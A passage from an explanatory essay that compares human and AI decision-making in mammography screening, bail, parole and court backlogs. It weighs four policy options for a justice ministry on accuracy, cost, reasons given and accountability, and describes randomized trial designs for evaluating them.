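This trial covers everything that happened after the AI gave its score, unlike a contest between a program and a radiologist. Its results therefore include any effects of radiologists ignoring good advice or relying on bad advice. The comparison is also demanding, because two independent readers are a better human procedure than one, and a bail algorithm usually has to beat only one judge. Germany's programme also uses two readers, and sometimes a conference to settle disagreements, according to *Nationwide real-world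 implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### Four options

A justice ministry that is unhappy with its judges' decisions has at least four options. It can keep the present procedure, improve it without AI, give judges AI advice or let AI decide.

The remedies in the second option correct different faults. Random case order would spread any disadvantage of a late hearing by chance, but it would not make a tired judge more accurate. Extra breaks help only if fatigue affects the decisions. Guidelines and averaging several judges' decisions reduce noise but not a prejudice that all the judges share. Training or rules about what judges may consider would be more useful against a shared prejudice.

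Results for the fourth option vary by task. In a second Swedish study described in the mammography review, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent interval 0.93 to 1.04). For bail, the algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city and worse than the judge in Wisconsin. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that timely completion of cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency fell by 5 percentage points when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning them, and rose by about 4 points when completion dates were suggested. These were different interventions, so the result does not prove that advice is generally better, but it shows that replacing people can remove their useful knowledge along with their errors.

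The options also differ on grounds other than accuracy.

| Option | Cost and delay | Reasons | Appeal and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present procedure | Existing budget and backlog | The judge gives them, but may omit what mattered | A higher court can review the ruling, and the judge answers for it |
| Improved human procedure | Random order is cheap, while extra judges are expensive | As now, with possible disagreement between judges | As now |
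| AI advice | Software, training and time for checking, perhaps offset by faster work | The judge may adopt reasons the AI drafted | The judge remains responsible but can blame the advice |
| AI decision | Probably the cheapest and fastest for each case | The AI can write them, but they may not explain its decision | Someone has to hear appeals and answer for the system |

AI can save money even when it does not make decisions more accurate. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved about $38 for every dollar spent. They valued the extra resolved cases at the salaries of the judges who would otherwise have decided them. The saving is smaller if the 6.3 per cent figure is too high, and the estimate leaves out the cost of any wrong rulings. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, so a backlog there may be due more to a shortage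 of judges than to faults in how they decide cases.

Accountability may rule out replacing people with AI altogether. In March 2025 Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI as a tool for courts but held that it must not replace judges (IPRI, 2025). A ministry elsewhere might accept AI decisions on parking fines, where a person can cheaply hear an appeal, but not on prison sentences.

A parole authority could compare the lawful procedures in a trial like the Swedish one. It would randomly assign prisoners to the procedures, then count new offences and days in prison for everyone, including those the board did not release. Comparing these totals avoids the problem of selective labels. If the law forbids AI decisions, researchers can still record what the AI would have decided and calculate the best and worst results those decisions could have had, given the data, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did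 in Wisconsin.
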